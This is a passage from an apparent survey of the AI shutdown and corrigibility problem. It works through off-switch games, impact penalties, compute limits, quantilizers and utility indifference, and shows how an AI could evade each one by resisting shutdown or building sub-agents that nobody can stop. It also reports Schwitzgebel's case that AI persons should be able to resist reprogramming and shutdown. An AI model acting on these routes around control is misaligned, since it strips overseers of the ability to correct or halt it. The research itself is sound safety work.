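The AI could also avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows what they want, and then build that. If the result is worth 9, this is its best option. The AI agrees that people know more than it does about the right goal, but it resists them anyway because it expects to get their knowledge without giving up control. It can resist before it has finished learning, because if it can predict that it will eventually stop deferring, it already has a reason to make sure it is still running then.

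Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their model. In their game, the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's use of the switch. They note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide whether to act.

A sub-agent gives the AI another way to do this. The AI could accept its own shutdown and leave behind a sub-agent that studies people before it acts. For the plan with a 0.7 probability of being good, a sub-agent that people can veto is worth 6.5, after subtracting the value lost by having the veto. A sub-agent that they can't veto, but that first finds out what they want, is worth 7 if finding out uses no resources and always gives the right answer. Even if it reaches the wrong answer 3 per cent of the time, it is worth 0.97 × 7 − 0.03 × 6 = 6.61. An AI that is still quite unsure what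 people want might therefore build a sub-agent that they can't stop, as long as it trusts the sub-agent to learn.

Making the AI believe it can't learn any more doesn't help. As Arbital points out, the AI defers only because it thinks people's actions depend on which utility function is right, and in that case it can learn by watching them. If some uncertainty can't be resolved, the AI will average over it and behave as if it had a fixed utility function.

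### How defenders of assistance games can reply

One reply is that an AI which has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting. If it refuses to shut down because it correctly judges that it can serve people better by continuing to run, people lose nothing by their own standards. Arbital accepts a version of this argument. If somebody knew how to specify an initial uncertainty that would reliably lead to true human values, the remaining task would be to build an AI with that uncertainty and let it learn. On this view, the danger is that the AI starts with assumptions that rule out the truth about what people value, which is a problem for almost any way of giving machines goals.

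This reply narrows the dispute by showing that a loss of deference is harmful only if the AI has learned the wrong thing or people later change their minds. But those are the cases in which people would most want an off switch, so the reply offers little reassurance to anyone who doubts that the AI will learn correctly. Sub-agents make a change of mind more serious, because an AI might send them out with conclusions that were correct at the time and no way to update them.

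Defenders can also argue that the uncertainty will last, because human preferences are complicated and a well-designed machine should never become sure of them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable method for solving assistance games, and says that it helped effectively in the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This is evidence that a machine can be useful without starting from a short list of goals, but not that a much more capable machine would stay uncertain about the things that matter for shutdown. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is only partly rational, a robot must have some uncertainty to keep its off switch, and concludes that designers should not use learning models that ignore uncertainty. Defenders would take this as advice on how to build the machine, but it also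 lets critics warn about what happens if the uncertainty runs out.

A third reply is that people value control for its own sake. If people assign a value of 1 to keeping the final say over a sub-agent, then at a probability of 0.99 the veto adds 1.2 in total and takes away only 0.5, so an AI that has learned human values well will include it. This is probably the best reply for sub-agents, because it doesn't depend on the AI staying ignorant. But it makes control one preference among many, and the AI may decide that something else people want matters more.

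### When the AI has the wrong idea of human values

Soares and colleagues raised a similar objection before the off-switch game existed. Their hypothetical AI, which drugs people to maximise their inner satisfaction, is uncertain about its utility function, but only about which drugs work best. It has no doubt that satisfaction is the right thing to maximise. When its programmers protest, it learns that they are dissatisfied, which is a reason to adjust the dose. Soares and colleagues call the example overly simplistic, but use it to argue that a system can change its apparent preferences in response to people and still resist when they try to correct the rule by which it learns.

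Suppose this AI builds sub-agents to manufacture and deliver the drugs. It might let people veto a particular drug, since it could learn something useful from their reaction, but it would have no such reason to let them veto the drugging itself. In the earlier calculation, it gives the bad outcome a probability of 0, so it gains nothing from a veto. If it expects people to use the veto half the time on a plan it values at 10, it expects to lose 5 by allowing the veto. The sub-agents wouldn't have wills of their own, because they would be doing exactly what their maker wants, but people would be unable to stop them.

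*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that errors of this kind can also defeat the formal model of assistance games, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In Carey's scenarios, programmers make a mistake in the set of reward functions that the machine treats as possible, and this can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey argues for systems that would obey under weaker assumptions, such as that one small module checked by people works properly, even if the machine's model of human values is entirely wrong.

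*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will respond properly to shutdown requests if, among other conditions, it knows the human's values, it can control its own shutdown, and the human asks for shutdown only when needed. The paper also warns that these conditions are restrictive and that such agents can often fail.

The missing piece seems to be an attitude described in Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*: the AI should recognize that its whole formula for learning values from people may be wrong, in a way it can't handle by averaging over one more possibility, and should therefore let people observe and correct it. Nobody has turned this into a precise design. An AI with this attitude would have a good reason to make its sub-agents correctable, since any mistake in its formula would affect them too.

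### Several agents that each accept correction

Even if an AI gets all this right and builds only sub-agents that wait for human approval when they work alone, Agrawal and colleagues show that those sub-agents may stop waiting when they work together. In their version of the off-switch game, one human oversees two agents, each of which can act, wait or switch itself off. The agents choose at the same time and can't communicate. The human and both agents receive the same payoff, but the agents may have different beliefs about what it will be.

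The result depends on how the values of the two actions combine. If the value of both together is the sum of their separate values, each agent contributes the same amount whatever the other does. The other agent's choice then doesn't affect its reasons, so agents that would each wait alone will also wait together. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for two agents and say the argument extends to any number.

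The proof doesn't hold for other combinations. In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a human manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total value is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The manager knows the true values but sometimes chooses wrongly.

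If agent 2 switches off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. If agent 2 launches its campaign, agent 1 expects −0.18 from waiting and −0.10 from acting, so it acts, because waiting could let the manager run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 thinks is bad. Agent 2 reasons in much the same way, and the only stable outcome in which neither agent chooses at random is that both launch without asking. Agent 1 then expects −0.10 and agent 2 expects 0.10, although they would have expected 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited.

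Sub-agents from the same maker might share its beliefs, which would remove this disagreement, but the problem can arise without disagreement. Agrawal and colleagues also consider two actions that are worth slightly more together than separately. The limit in their example is 0.5, so an agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 will wait if it is alone. If combining the actions adds 0.15, this agent's action is worth 0.55 once the other agent acts, so it will act too. Two sub-agents with identical beliefs could therefore each bypass the human because each expects the other to do so.

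In an earlier draft, Agrawal and colleagues described two nations whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Both get a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for their governments and 3 if both act at once, but a system that waits while the other acts gets 2. Waiting together and acting together are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each system expects the other to do.

These results don't directly apply to an AI that builds other agents, because no agent in the model creates another. Agrawal and colleagues leave hierarchies and communication for future work, and either could make the problem better or worse. A maker that understood the problem could design its sub-agents so that their contributions simply add up, or reward them for waiting together. But it couldn't show that a team is correctable just by testing each member separately. Human error is part of the problem here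 as well, because if the human were perfectly rational and the agents were certain of all the values, waiting would never be worse than acting, however the values combined.

### Whether people would want beings with their own goals

In all these cases an independent sub-agent is a mistake, but people might also want one. Parents usually hope their children will develop their own aims, and somebody might want an artificial child that does the same. An AI that satisfies human preferences could then build an agent that keeps its own goals even when the AI would later prefer it to change them. That agent would have a will of its own by the test used here, and the AI would have created it deliberately because the AI wants only what humans value.

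In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that independence would be a moral requirement for some AI systems. He concludes that no AI person should be safe and aligned. An AI person is one whose moral standing is similar to a human's, perhaps because it is conscious and can suffer, reason and flourish. He calls an AI safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals.

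Schwitzgebel's main example is Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is an artificial friend whose makers designed her to care only about the child she serves. She is happy and almost entirely harmless, but Schwitzgebel thinks creating her would be an atrocity, because her makers left her unable to value herself as an equal. He believes a person should be able to question the values its makers gave it, and to resist oppression, reprogramming and shutdown, by force if the situation is bad enough.

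Steve Petersen has defended creating willing servants. As Schwitzgebel reports his argument, a human can reasonably think it over and decide to wash dishes for a living, so designers could reasonably make an AI that would think it over and reach the same conclusion. Schwitzgebel replies that the human can quit, and had, or should have had, a long childhood in which to explore and reject other people's values. He describes a custodian at his university who likes his job, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. A robot could choose that life without lacking self-respect, but it wouldn't hand over its motorcycle just because a human wanted it, so it would be neither safe nor aligned.

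Much of this disagreement depends on whether self-respect matters apart from happiness. Schwitzgebel thinks it does, and argues that it would be strange to owe respect to every person except oneself. He admits that his direct appeal to intuition won't persuade people who don't share it, and that a classical utilitarian would probably approve of a world full of delighted servants. An AI that learned its values from humans would encounter both views.

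The safety objection is that such a person might do enormous damage. Soares and colleagues think that failure to make a highly autonomous agent correctable is reason enough to abandon a project. The comparison with parents is also weaker than it looks, because children grow up with roughly the same abilities as everyone else and can't copy themselves. Schwitzgebel takes these dangers seriously, and would allow an exception if creating one safe and aligned superintelligent person were the only way to save humanity, but he doesn't say how much smaller the danger could be and still justify one.

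Schwitzgebel's view doesn't give an AI a reason to build independent crane software, because it applies only to systems with humanlike moral standing. People who want obedient machines can build ones without it, and he advises against designing a system to be safe and aligned unless its designers know it lacks that standing. The same advice applies to the AI that does the building. If an AI that wants only what humans value were itself a person, it would be like Klara, and Schwitzgebel would object to creating it.

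An AI deciding whether to create an independent person would face an unusual version of the off-switch game. People would need to use their veto before the person exists, because afterwards the person may be entitled to refuse shutdown. With the values from the first sub-agent example, going ahead without permission is worth 1 and asking first is worth 7. An AI that was uncertain about what people value would therefore ask, but one that was sure people's deeper values favour independent beings might not, even if most people would have said no.

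## Why limits on effort or impact may not bind sub-agents

An AI that is confident and wrong about what people value will do less harm if it can't do very much. Designers might therefore limit its means as well as its goal, for example by capping its computing, letting it stop when a result is good enough, or penalising it for changing the world. Armstrong pointed out a weakness of such limits in *The subagent problem is really hard*. An AI that must achieve X within a fixed number of computer cycles can comply by creating an uncapped sub-agent to pursue X, as long as creating it takes few enough cycles, because the rule covers only what the AI itself does.

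Such a sub-agent may want exactly what its maker wants and differ only in lacking the limit, but that difference is enough to defeat the limit's purpose.

### Stopping at "good enough"

A maximiser looks for the plan with the highest expected score, while a satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a target. Suppose the AI managing the building site is a satisficer that scores plans from 0 to 100 and has a target of 90. It could run the site cautiously, with an expected score of 92, or build a sub-agent that maximises the score, with an expected score of 99. Both plans reach the target, so the AI's rule permits it to build the maximiser. If the cautious plan scored only 88, only building the maximiser would be acceptable.

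Armstrong made this argument in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. He compared the expected value of a utility function U in two cases:

E(U, if an agent maximises U) ≥ E(U, if an agent satisfices U)

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the maximiser does at least as well unless others punish it for being a maximiser. A satisficer that needs a complicated plan to reach its target can therefore turn itself into a maximiser, which then does the planning. Readers added that a satisficer that couldn't change its own code could build a separate maximiser, which might keep running unsupervised after the satisficer had reached its target.

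The post's title is stronger than its argument supports. A satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to change anything. It is indifferent between acceptable plans unless its designers give it a way to break ties. The designers could make it prefer the most cautious acceptable plan, but this would help only when a cautious plan reaches the target.

A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which indifference turns into a preference. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would turn down the 9 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser, though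 sending a maximiser to play for her would work equally well. Another reader replied that an agent that chose its whole strategy in advance would turn down the 9 without any rewriting. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser.

If the satisficer is required to *stay* above its target, it could blind itself or switch itself off once it expects to reach the target, because no bad news could then lower its expectations.

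### Budgets of computation

Suppose the managing AI is limited to a million computing steps, and designing the building takes a billion. Starting a design program on rented computers takes ten thousand. If the limit covers only the AI's own processor, the AI can finish the job only by renting the computers. A tighter limit makes such delegation more likely, because the AI can do fewer tasks alone.

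The extra computing power can also bring back the danger the budget was meant to prevent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, considers a small agent that gains a lot of computing power by using copies of itself. The agent could then try a brute-force search, and might find a solution that scores well by its measure of success but isn't what anyone wanted.

Designers could include the sub-agents' computing in the budget, but they would need to decide which machines count as sub-agents, and Armstrong doubts that anyone can define the term securely. They would also need a way to enforce the limit. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) includes an interlock that shuts an AI down when the projected combined power of the AI and its sub-agents exceeds a threshold. If the AI is about to build something too powerful, the interlock may stop it before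 it finishes. But if the combined power passes the threshold only after the sub-agent has started running, the interlock stops the AI and leaves the sub-agent running. Holtman doesn't expect the sub-agent to have its own interlock, because adding one wouldn't help the AI earn more reward.

### Penalties on an agent's own power

An impact penalty discourages an AI from changing the world more than its task requires. Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein give the general form in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017):

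U = u − μR

Here u is the AI's score for its task, R measures its impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. u has an upper limit but R does not, so the AI can't justify an enormous impact by an even larger gain on its task. The hard part is choosing R.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation. An agent that seizes control of a factory, or wrecks it, changes how well it could pursue many goals besides its own. The designers therefore give it a list of auxiliary goals and penalise it for any change in its ability to achieve them. In situation s, the agent's score for an action a is:

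reward for a − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then devoted itself to that goal. ∅ means doing nothing, Σ sums over the auxiliary goals, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the agent could score 10 and 6 on two auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and taking over a neighbour's machinery would change these scores to 13 and 5. The changes add up to 4, and dividing by 16, the sum of the original scores, gives 0.25. If λ is 1, the penalty reduces a reward of 1 to 0.75.

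The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, partly because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. Turner and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without causing side effects, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it couldn't be retrieved. Five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects that nobody had described to it. But the agent could only move in four directions or stand still, so the tests couldn't show what an agent would do if it could build another agent.

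### Why the penalty can miss a sub-agent

Armstrong added that ability in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a 2020 post about a robot that can assemble a helper from parts lying nearby. The robot earns a reward when either machine reaches a blue button. The auxiliary goal is to have a red button pressed, so the penalty depends on how quickly the robot could make that happen. At the start, the robot is eight moves from the red button.

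Suppose each move of delay multiplies the value of pressing the red button by 0.9. The value is then 0.9⁸ = 0.43 at the start and 0.9 from one move away. The table shows the penalty for gaining ability, compared with a world where the robot never acts.

| What happens | Value the robot could get from the red button | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stays where it started | 0.43 | 0 |
| The robot walks past the red button, one move away | 0.90 | 0.47 |
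| A helper that obeys the robot walks past the red button | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| A helper that the robot can't redirect walks past the red button | 0.43 | 0 |

The penalty depends on what *the robot* could achieve if it devoted itself to the red button. The calculation treats the helper's program as a fixed part of the robot's surroundings, so the helper's closeness to the button doesn't change the penalty unless the robot can give the helper orders. Armstrong considers adding the helper's abilities to the penalty, but someone would then have to identify the helper and specify what else it could have done. He asks what that would mean for a boulder rolling past the button, since a boulder can't decide to turn.

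To avoid the penalty, the robot has to give up some control over its helper. Holtman argued that an AI would usually want sub-agents it can redirect, but a penalty on gaining power works against that incentive and can reward the AI for building sub-agents that nobody, including the AI itself, can redirect. A principal who could still correct the AI would then be unable to use it to correct the sub-agents.

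Penalties on *losing* ability have the opposite effect. In another version of the example, the robot has only one set of legs and must give them to the helper. If the helper won't take orders, the robot can no longer get the red button pressed and incurs a penalty, so it has a reason to keep the helper obedient. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Holtman similarly expects penalties that preserve an agent's flexibility to discourage it from building sub-agents it can't easily stop or redirect. But such penalties don't keep the agent weak. In *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel observe that a powerful enough agent can change the world a great deal while keeping all its options open.

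Attainable utility preservation penalises both gains and losses, which leaves less room for a sub-agent that avoids both penalties. Armstrong thinks a clever agent could still get around them with a sub-agent that it only partly controls. The sub-agent wouldn't have to eliminate the penalty, because anything useful the agent did by itself would probably incur some penalty too.

How free the helper is depends on what the penalty compares the world with. If the penalty compares it with a world in which the robot never acted, the helper can gain the *ability* to press the red button but can't press it without causing a penalty. If the penalty instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, as Turner and colleagues prefer, a robot that has built its helper can stand still and incur no penalty, whatever the helper does.

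### Turner's reply

In a comment on Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, Turner agreed that an agent could make the formal measure of its power stop matching its real power. He considered this the main open problem in impact measurement, but thought it came from the design of the measure, not from any difficulty in specifying values.

Turner then proposed dropping the auxiliary goals and penalising the agent for becoming better able to achieve *its own* goal. An agent mostly wants power because power helps with its goal, so if it built a sub-agent that kept its measured ability low, it would have to give up what it wanted the power for. Armstrong replied that the agent could nevertheless stand still once the sub-agent existed, and that it might time the construction so that no single step appeared to increase its ability. Turner accepted most of this, but noted that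 the change had closed many other loopholes, and expected further work on how to measure inaction. His proposal removes some of the reasons for building sub-agents but doesn't forbid it, and while Armstrong's objection stands, it doesn't reliably limit their influence.

Armstrong concludes more generally that an agent can evade any penalty based on its own future options by restricting those options. If the robot made itself unable to turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button without a penalty, because it could no longer turn towards the button. Creating sub-agents is a particularly flexible way of doing the same thing.

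A reader of Armstrong's illustrated post considered something like penalising the abilities of everyone in the environment, but found that the agent would then have an incentive to stop humans from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. The reader concluded that the measure has a loophole because it doesn't distinguish humans from sub-agents, and suspected that a robust measure would have to encode details of the environment, much as people use many facts to decide whether parents are responsible for a vase their son has broken. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility a red herring.

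### Penalties on total change

A penalty can avoid this problem by measuring what happens to the world, whoever causes it. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals, which Armstrong calls "twenty billion questions", the designers describe the world with billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI predicts these features and compares them with its prediction for a world where it was never switched on.

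Naiff and Goel explain that such a measure applies equally whether the AI acts directly or through a sub-agent. It also covers an AI that persuades a human to do the work, which a ban on sub-agents might miss. The AI may still build sub-agents, but it has a reason to keep their total effect small.

The result depends on choosing the right features. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI whose actions slightly disturb the Earth's orbit, which over a billion years would move the planets significantly off their expected orbits. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison. The list of features therefore has to reflect what people care about, and a sub-agent could do great harm through anything left out.

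The designers also have to choose μ, the weight on the impact penalty. They could start with a very high value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI becomes useful. This is safe only if the AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous, and if people can recognise the stage in between. Armstrong also worries about sub-agents, because the penalty neither prevents an AI from building them nor makes it remove them. Any it builds will still be there if the definition of impact turns out to have a loophole.

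He thought the most promising version for controlling sub-agents was one that requires the AI to leave no detectable sign that it ever existed. The AI would then have a reason to remove its sub-agents when it finished, which could prevent lasting sub-agents but not temporary ones.

### Choosing at random from good plans

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how hard an agent optimises. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem using the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary plans, such as those a human trader might follow, ranks them by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

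With a thousand plans and q = 0.1, a quantilizer picks one of the best hundred at random. Each plan is at most ten times as likely as it was in the original collection. If human managers would build an unlimited sub-agent once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would do so at most once in a hundred thousand. Over a thousand separate decisions, the risk could reach about 1 per cent.

This protects well if ordinary plans almost never include dangerous sub-agents, but starting AI agents is already a routine part of some human work. If 5 per cent of the ordinary plans involve starting an AI agent, and those plans score well, they could make up half of the best tenth. Quantilizing therefore makes *unusual* sub-agents unlikely but not impossible, and it does not limit the influence of any sub-agent that the agent builds. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizing agent has no special reason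 to preserve its method of choosing in the agents it creates.

### Systems with no reason to affect the world

Designers can also try to remove the motive for building sub-agents. An AI confined to answering questions may still have that motive. Armstrong imagines one that stays in its sealed computer while plotting to create a free copy of itself. The counterfactual oracle in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* is meant to gain nothing by influencing people through its answers, because it chooses the answer that would best predict the future if people saw only a blank screen.

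If people ask how many cranes will be in use next month, an ordinary predictor might find an answer that persuades them to make it come true, perhaps by building an agent to manage the cranes. The counterfactual oracle has no reason to do this, because it calculates its answers as if nobody will read them. Somebody might still read a prediction and decide to build an agent, but the oracle wouldn't have chosen the answer for that purpose.

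The design removes one incentive to bring sub-agents into existence but doesn't limit those that people build anyway. It also limits the system's uses, since an oracle that only makes predictions can't run a building site. Holtman identifies another problem. If people who see a blank screen would consult a second oracle, the first oracle's predictions would depend on the second one's output.

### Restrictions an agent would choose to keep

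Whether an agent passes a restriction on to its sub-agent depends partly on whether leaving it out would hinder the agent's own goal. A satisficer still reaches its target if its sub-agent maximises. An AI with a computing limit usually does better if its sub-agent has no such limit. Neither agent has a reason to build its restriction into a sub-agent, even though neither is trying to get rid of its own.

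A reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* suggested a goal that would make an agent behave differently. The agent scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. A sub-agent that made as many paperclips as possible would pass 11 and bring the score to 0, so the agent would keep its upper limit and build sub-agents that stay within it.

A goal-restricted AI would have no similar reason to limit its sub-agents' effort. Armstrong replied that such an agent is still a maximiser, but with a bounded utility function. In his original post, he warns that it may obsessively count the paperclips it already has. If utility depends on the actual number of paperclips, a sub-agent that is 99 per cent sure it has made ten can still gain by using more resources to become 99.9 per cent sure.

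Penalties on total change come closer to a lasting limit on effort. The AI's score falls if its sub-agents cause too much change, so it has a reason to make them careful too. In attainable utility preservation, the penalty is also part of the agent's goal, and the agent may pass it on unchanged. But the discussion of Armstrong's *Appendix* shows that the inherited penalty still refers to the *first* agent. Crane software could follow a rule that the managing AI must not gain power, and still become very powerful itself. To bind sub-agents, a restriction therefore has to be part of the agent's goal and apply to whichever agent is acting.

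Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) still uses a version of attainable utility preservation, but only as one of five objectives. It ranks below deference to humans, keeping the off switch accessible and telling the truth, and above the task itself. Nayebi proves an upper bound on the probability that an agent that creates other agents will violate any of the safety requirements, including the requirement that the new agents be corrigible too. The proof assumes the system has learned each objective with little error and plans almost optimally.

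## Why indifference to shutdown does not extend to sub-agents

Limits on effort or impact can fail to bind sub-agents because the agent has no reason to pass them on, or because they refer only to the agent itself. A duty to accept shutdown can fail too, even if it is designed to avoid both faults. Designers could write the duty into the agent's utility function, with a low score if the agent shuts down while its machines keep running. Soares and colleagues studied a design of this kind and proved that the low score would not affect what the agent builds.

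### Two actions and a button

In the model, the AI first takes an action, such as writing the software for the cranes on a building site. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the AI observes which. Finally, the AI either continues building or shuts down.

The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal utility function, Uₙ, is their first attempt to state their goals, and it may be wrong. The shutdown utility function, Uₛ, measures how well the AI has shut down. It must depend on the AI's first action as well as its last, because an AI that switches off its own hardware but leaves behind a successor nobody can stop hasn't fully shut down.

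Soares and colleagues look for a way to combine the two into a single utility function, U, that meets five requirements:

1. U gives the AI a reason to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. U gives it a reason to build sub-agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
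5. Otherwise, the AI maximises Uₙ.

The simplest way to combine Uₙ and Uₛ is to score the AI by Uₙ if nobody presses the button and by Uₛ if somebody does. Suppose finishing the project is worth 100, a clean shutdown is worth 50, and the chance of a press is 10 per cent. The AI expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95, so it would give up anything less than 5 to ensure nobody presses the button. If a clean shutdown is worth 150 instead, the AI would rather shut down than finish the project. Soares and colleagues warn that if such an AI couldn't reach the button, it might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press it.

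Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 100 works only while the project is also worth 100. If the AI won the lottery, it could achieve more of its normal goal, and would again have a reason to prevent shutdown.

### Compensation that follows the AI's prospects

The idea of adjusting the payoff automatically comes from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Armstrong imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turned against humanity. Normally the AI would try to take control of the detonator first, but it would have no reason to if it valued an explosion exactly as much as success.

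Soares and colleagues adapt this to the shutdown button:

U = Uₙ, if nobody presses the button

U = Uₛ + f(a), if somebody presses it

f(a) = N(a) − S(a)

Here a is the AI's first action, N(a) is the normal utility the AI can expect after that action if nobody presses the button, and S(a) is the shutdown utility it can expect if somebody does. The correction term f(a) therefore adds the normal utility the AI could have expected without the press and subtracts the shutdown utility it expects.

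When the AI chooses its second action, it has already taken its first, so f(a) is fixed. If it sees that the button has been pressed, it therefore chooses the action that scores best under Uₛ, which meets the first requirement.

The first action is different. If p is the chance of a press after action a, the AI expects:

(1 − p) × N(a) + p × [S(a) + N(a) − S(a)] = N(a)

When the AI compares two first actions, it prefers the one with the higher N (Theorem 4 of the 2015 paper). The chance that the shutdown button is pressed doesn't affect this comparison, so the AI won't give up any normal utility to change that chance.

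But S(a) has dropped out too. By Theorem 6, if one action is even slightly better than another by N, the AI chooses it, no matter how much better the other is by S.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains this with a casino game. A gambler splits $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the gambler keeps. Before the toss, the casino adjusts the blue box to match the red one. The gambler should put all $100 in the red box, because money in the blue box makes no difference.

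### What happens on the building site

Soares and colleagues illustrate the result with the AI that writes the software for a building site's machinery. Suppose unstoppable machines have a normal value of 100, and machines that halt safely have a normal value of 99.9 because the stop feature takes a little extra work. If somebody presses the button, the unstoppable machines have a shutdown value of −1000 and the others 0.

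| | Unstoppable machines | Stoppable machines |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value, N | 100 | 99.9 |
| Shutdown value, S | −1000 | 0 |
| Correction, N − S | 1100 | 99.9 |
| Total if nobody presses the button | 100 | 99.9 |
| Total if somebody presses it | 100 | 99.9 |

The AI builds the unstoppable machines to gain 0.1 utility. The shutdown utility function penalises them, but the correction cancels the whole penalty. Increasing the penalty to a million would make no difference, because the correction would grow to match it.

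Arbital's *Utility indifference* traces the fault to the minus sign in the correction. The correction subtracts the shutdown value, so anything that makes a shutdown go worse makes the correction larger.

Without the correction, the AI would have a reason to build stoppable machines, but also a reason to interfere with the button. If the chance of a press were 10 per cent, it would expect 89.91 from stoppable machines and −10 from unstoppable ones. It would build unstoppable machines only if the chance of a press were below about 1 in 10,000. But once it had built stoppable machines, it would give up almost 10 to make sure that nobody pressed the button. The correction removes both reasons at once, so the AI has no reason to interfere with the button or to prepare for a press.

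The AI would be indifferent between stoppable and unstoppable machines if both had the same normal value, so Theorem 6 doesn't show that it prefers unstoppable ones. It might even build stoppable machines for its own convenience, since Holtman expects an AI to want sub-agents it can redirect. Once the button was pressed, it would use those controls to halt the cranes, because it would then be following Uₛ. But the principal would be relying on luck, because the AI would install the controls only where they helped with its normal work. If they took even a little extra programming time or computing power, the AI could decide to leave them out.

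The AI also would not build stoppable sub-agents to reassure its programmers. Soares and colleagues note that extra effort to make a sub-agent correctable could help convince programmers that the AI itself is correctable, which would make them less likely to press the shutdown button. But an indifferent AI would not give up anything to make them less likely to press it.

*Human Control* describes the gap more formally, using a model that separates the AI's decision to obey from the event that the AI and all its sub-agents have shut down. It proves that indifference leads to obedience under several assumptions, including that the AI can still shut everything down after any first action that is best for its normal goal. Unstoppable cranes break that assumption. Carey found that a cruder version of indifference also fails to make systems preserve their shutdown behaviour in sub-agents.

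### The AI's own successors

The same reasoning applies when the AI rewrites itself. Arbital concludes that a self-modifying AI with this correction won't keep its shutdown function, because the correction makes up for the disaster that would follow a press of the shutdown button. The AI therefore gains by removing the function if doing so saves anything.

In 2010, Armstrong expected that an indifferent AI would replace its utility function only with another indifferent one, as long as indifference brought it no disadvantage. But he added that this wasn't automatically true, and that designers would need great care to maintain indifference in a self-improving AI.

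In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) report a related weakness. They give an agent a corrective reward when it changes from one goal to another, and note that the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting that reward. A successor might therefore lack the correction.

The paper's main example also shows why anyone would want an agent that doesn't prepare for its next goal. A robot at a concert gives wristbands to people who seem old enough to drink, and later earns rewards for selling drinks to anyone who has a wristband. If it adds the two rewards together, it gives everybody a wristband. The corrective reward cancels what it would gain from the extra sales, so it goes back to judging people's ages. But the same indifference makes the agent on the building site leave the cranes running, because it doesn't prepare for its next goal, a safe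 shutdown.

### A machine the AI does have a reason to build

The correction can also give the AI a reason to build something harmful. By Theorem 4, the AI chooses its first action as if it were certain that the button won't be pressed. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss that gives the AI a normal utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the AI only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10, because the button now stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads.

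The arm doesn't affect the coin, but the AI calculates as if it did. In a more complicated situation, the AI might need a capable sub-agent to do the arm's job. The AI would also have a reason to stop people from pressing the button after *good* news, perhaps by changing the people.

Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about the AI's choices might fix this problem, but they consider the sub-agent problem harder. They say Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids the sub-agent failure but still makes the AI act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* suggests that some of these problems are not limited to one formula. It proves that no agent can robustly and coherently meet both a weak condition for indifference to an event such as shutdown and a condition for making sensible bets when its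 choices don't change the event's probability.

### The fourth requirement against the fifth

The failure with sub-agents occurs because two of the requirements conflict whenever a stop feature reduces Uₙ at all. Under the fifth, the AI must maximise Uₙ until somebody presses the button, and an AI that did exactly that would take the extra 0.1. Under the fourth, it must build the stoppable machines.

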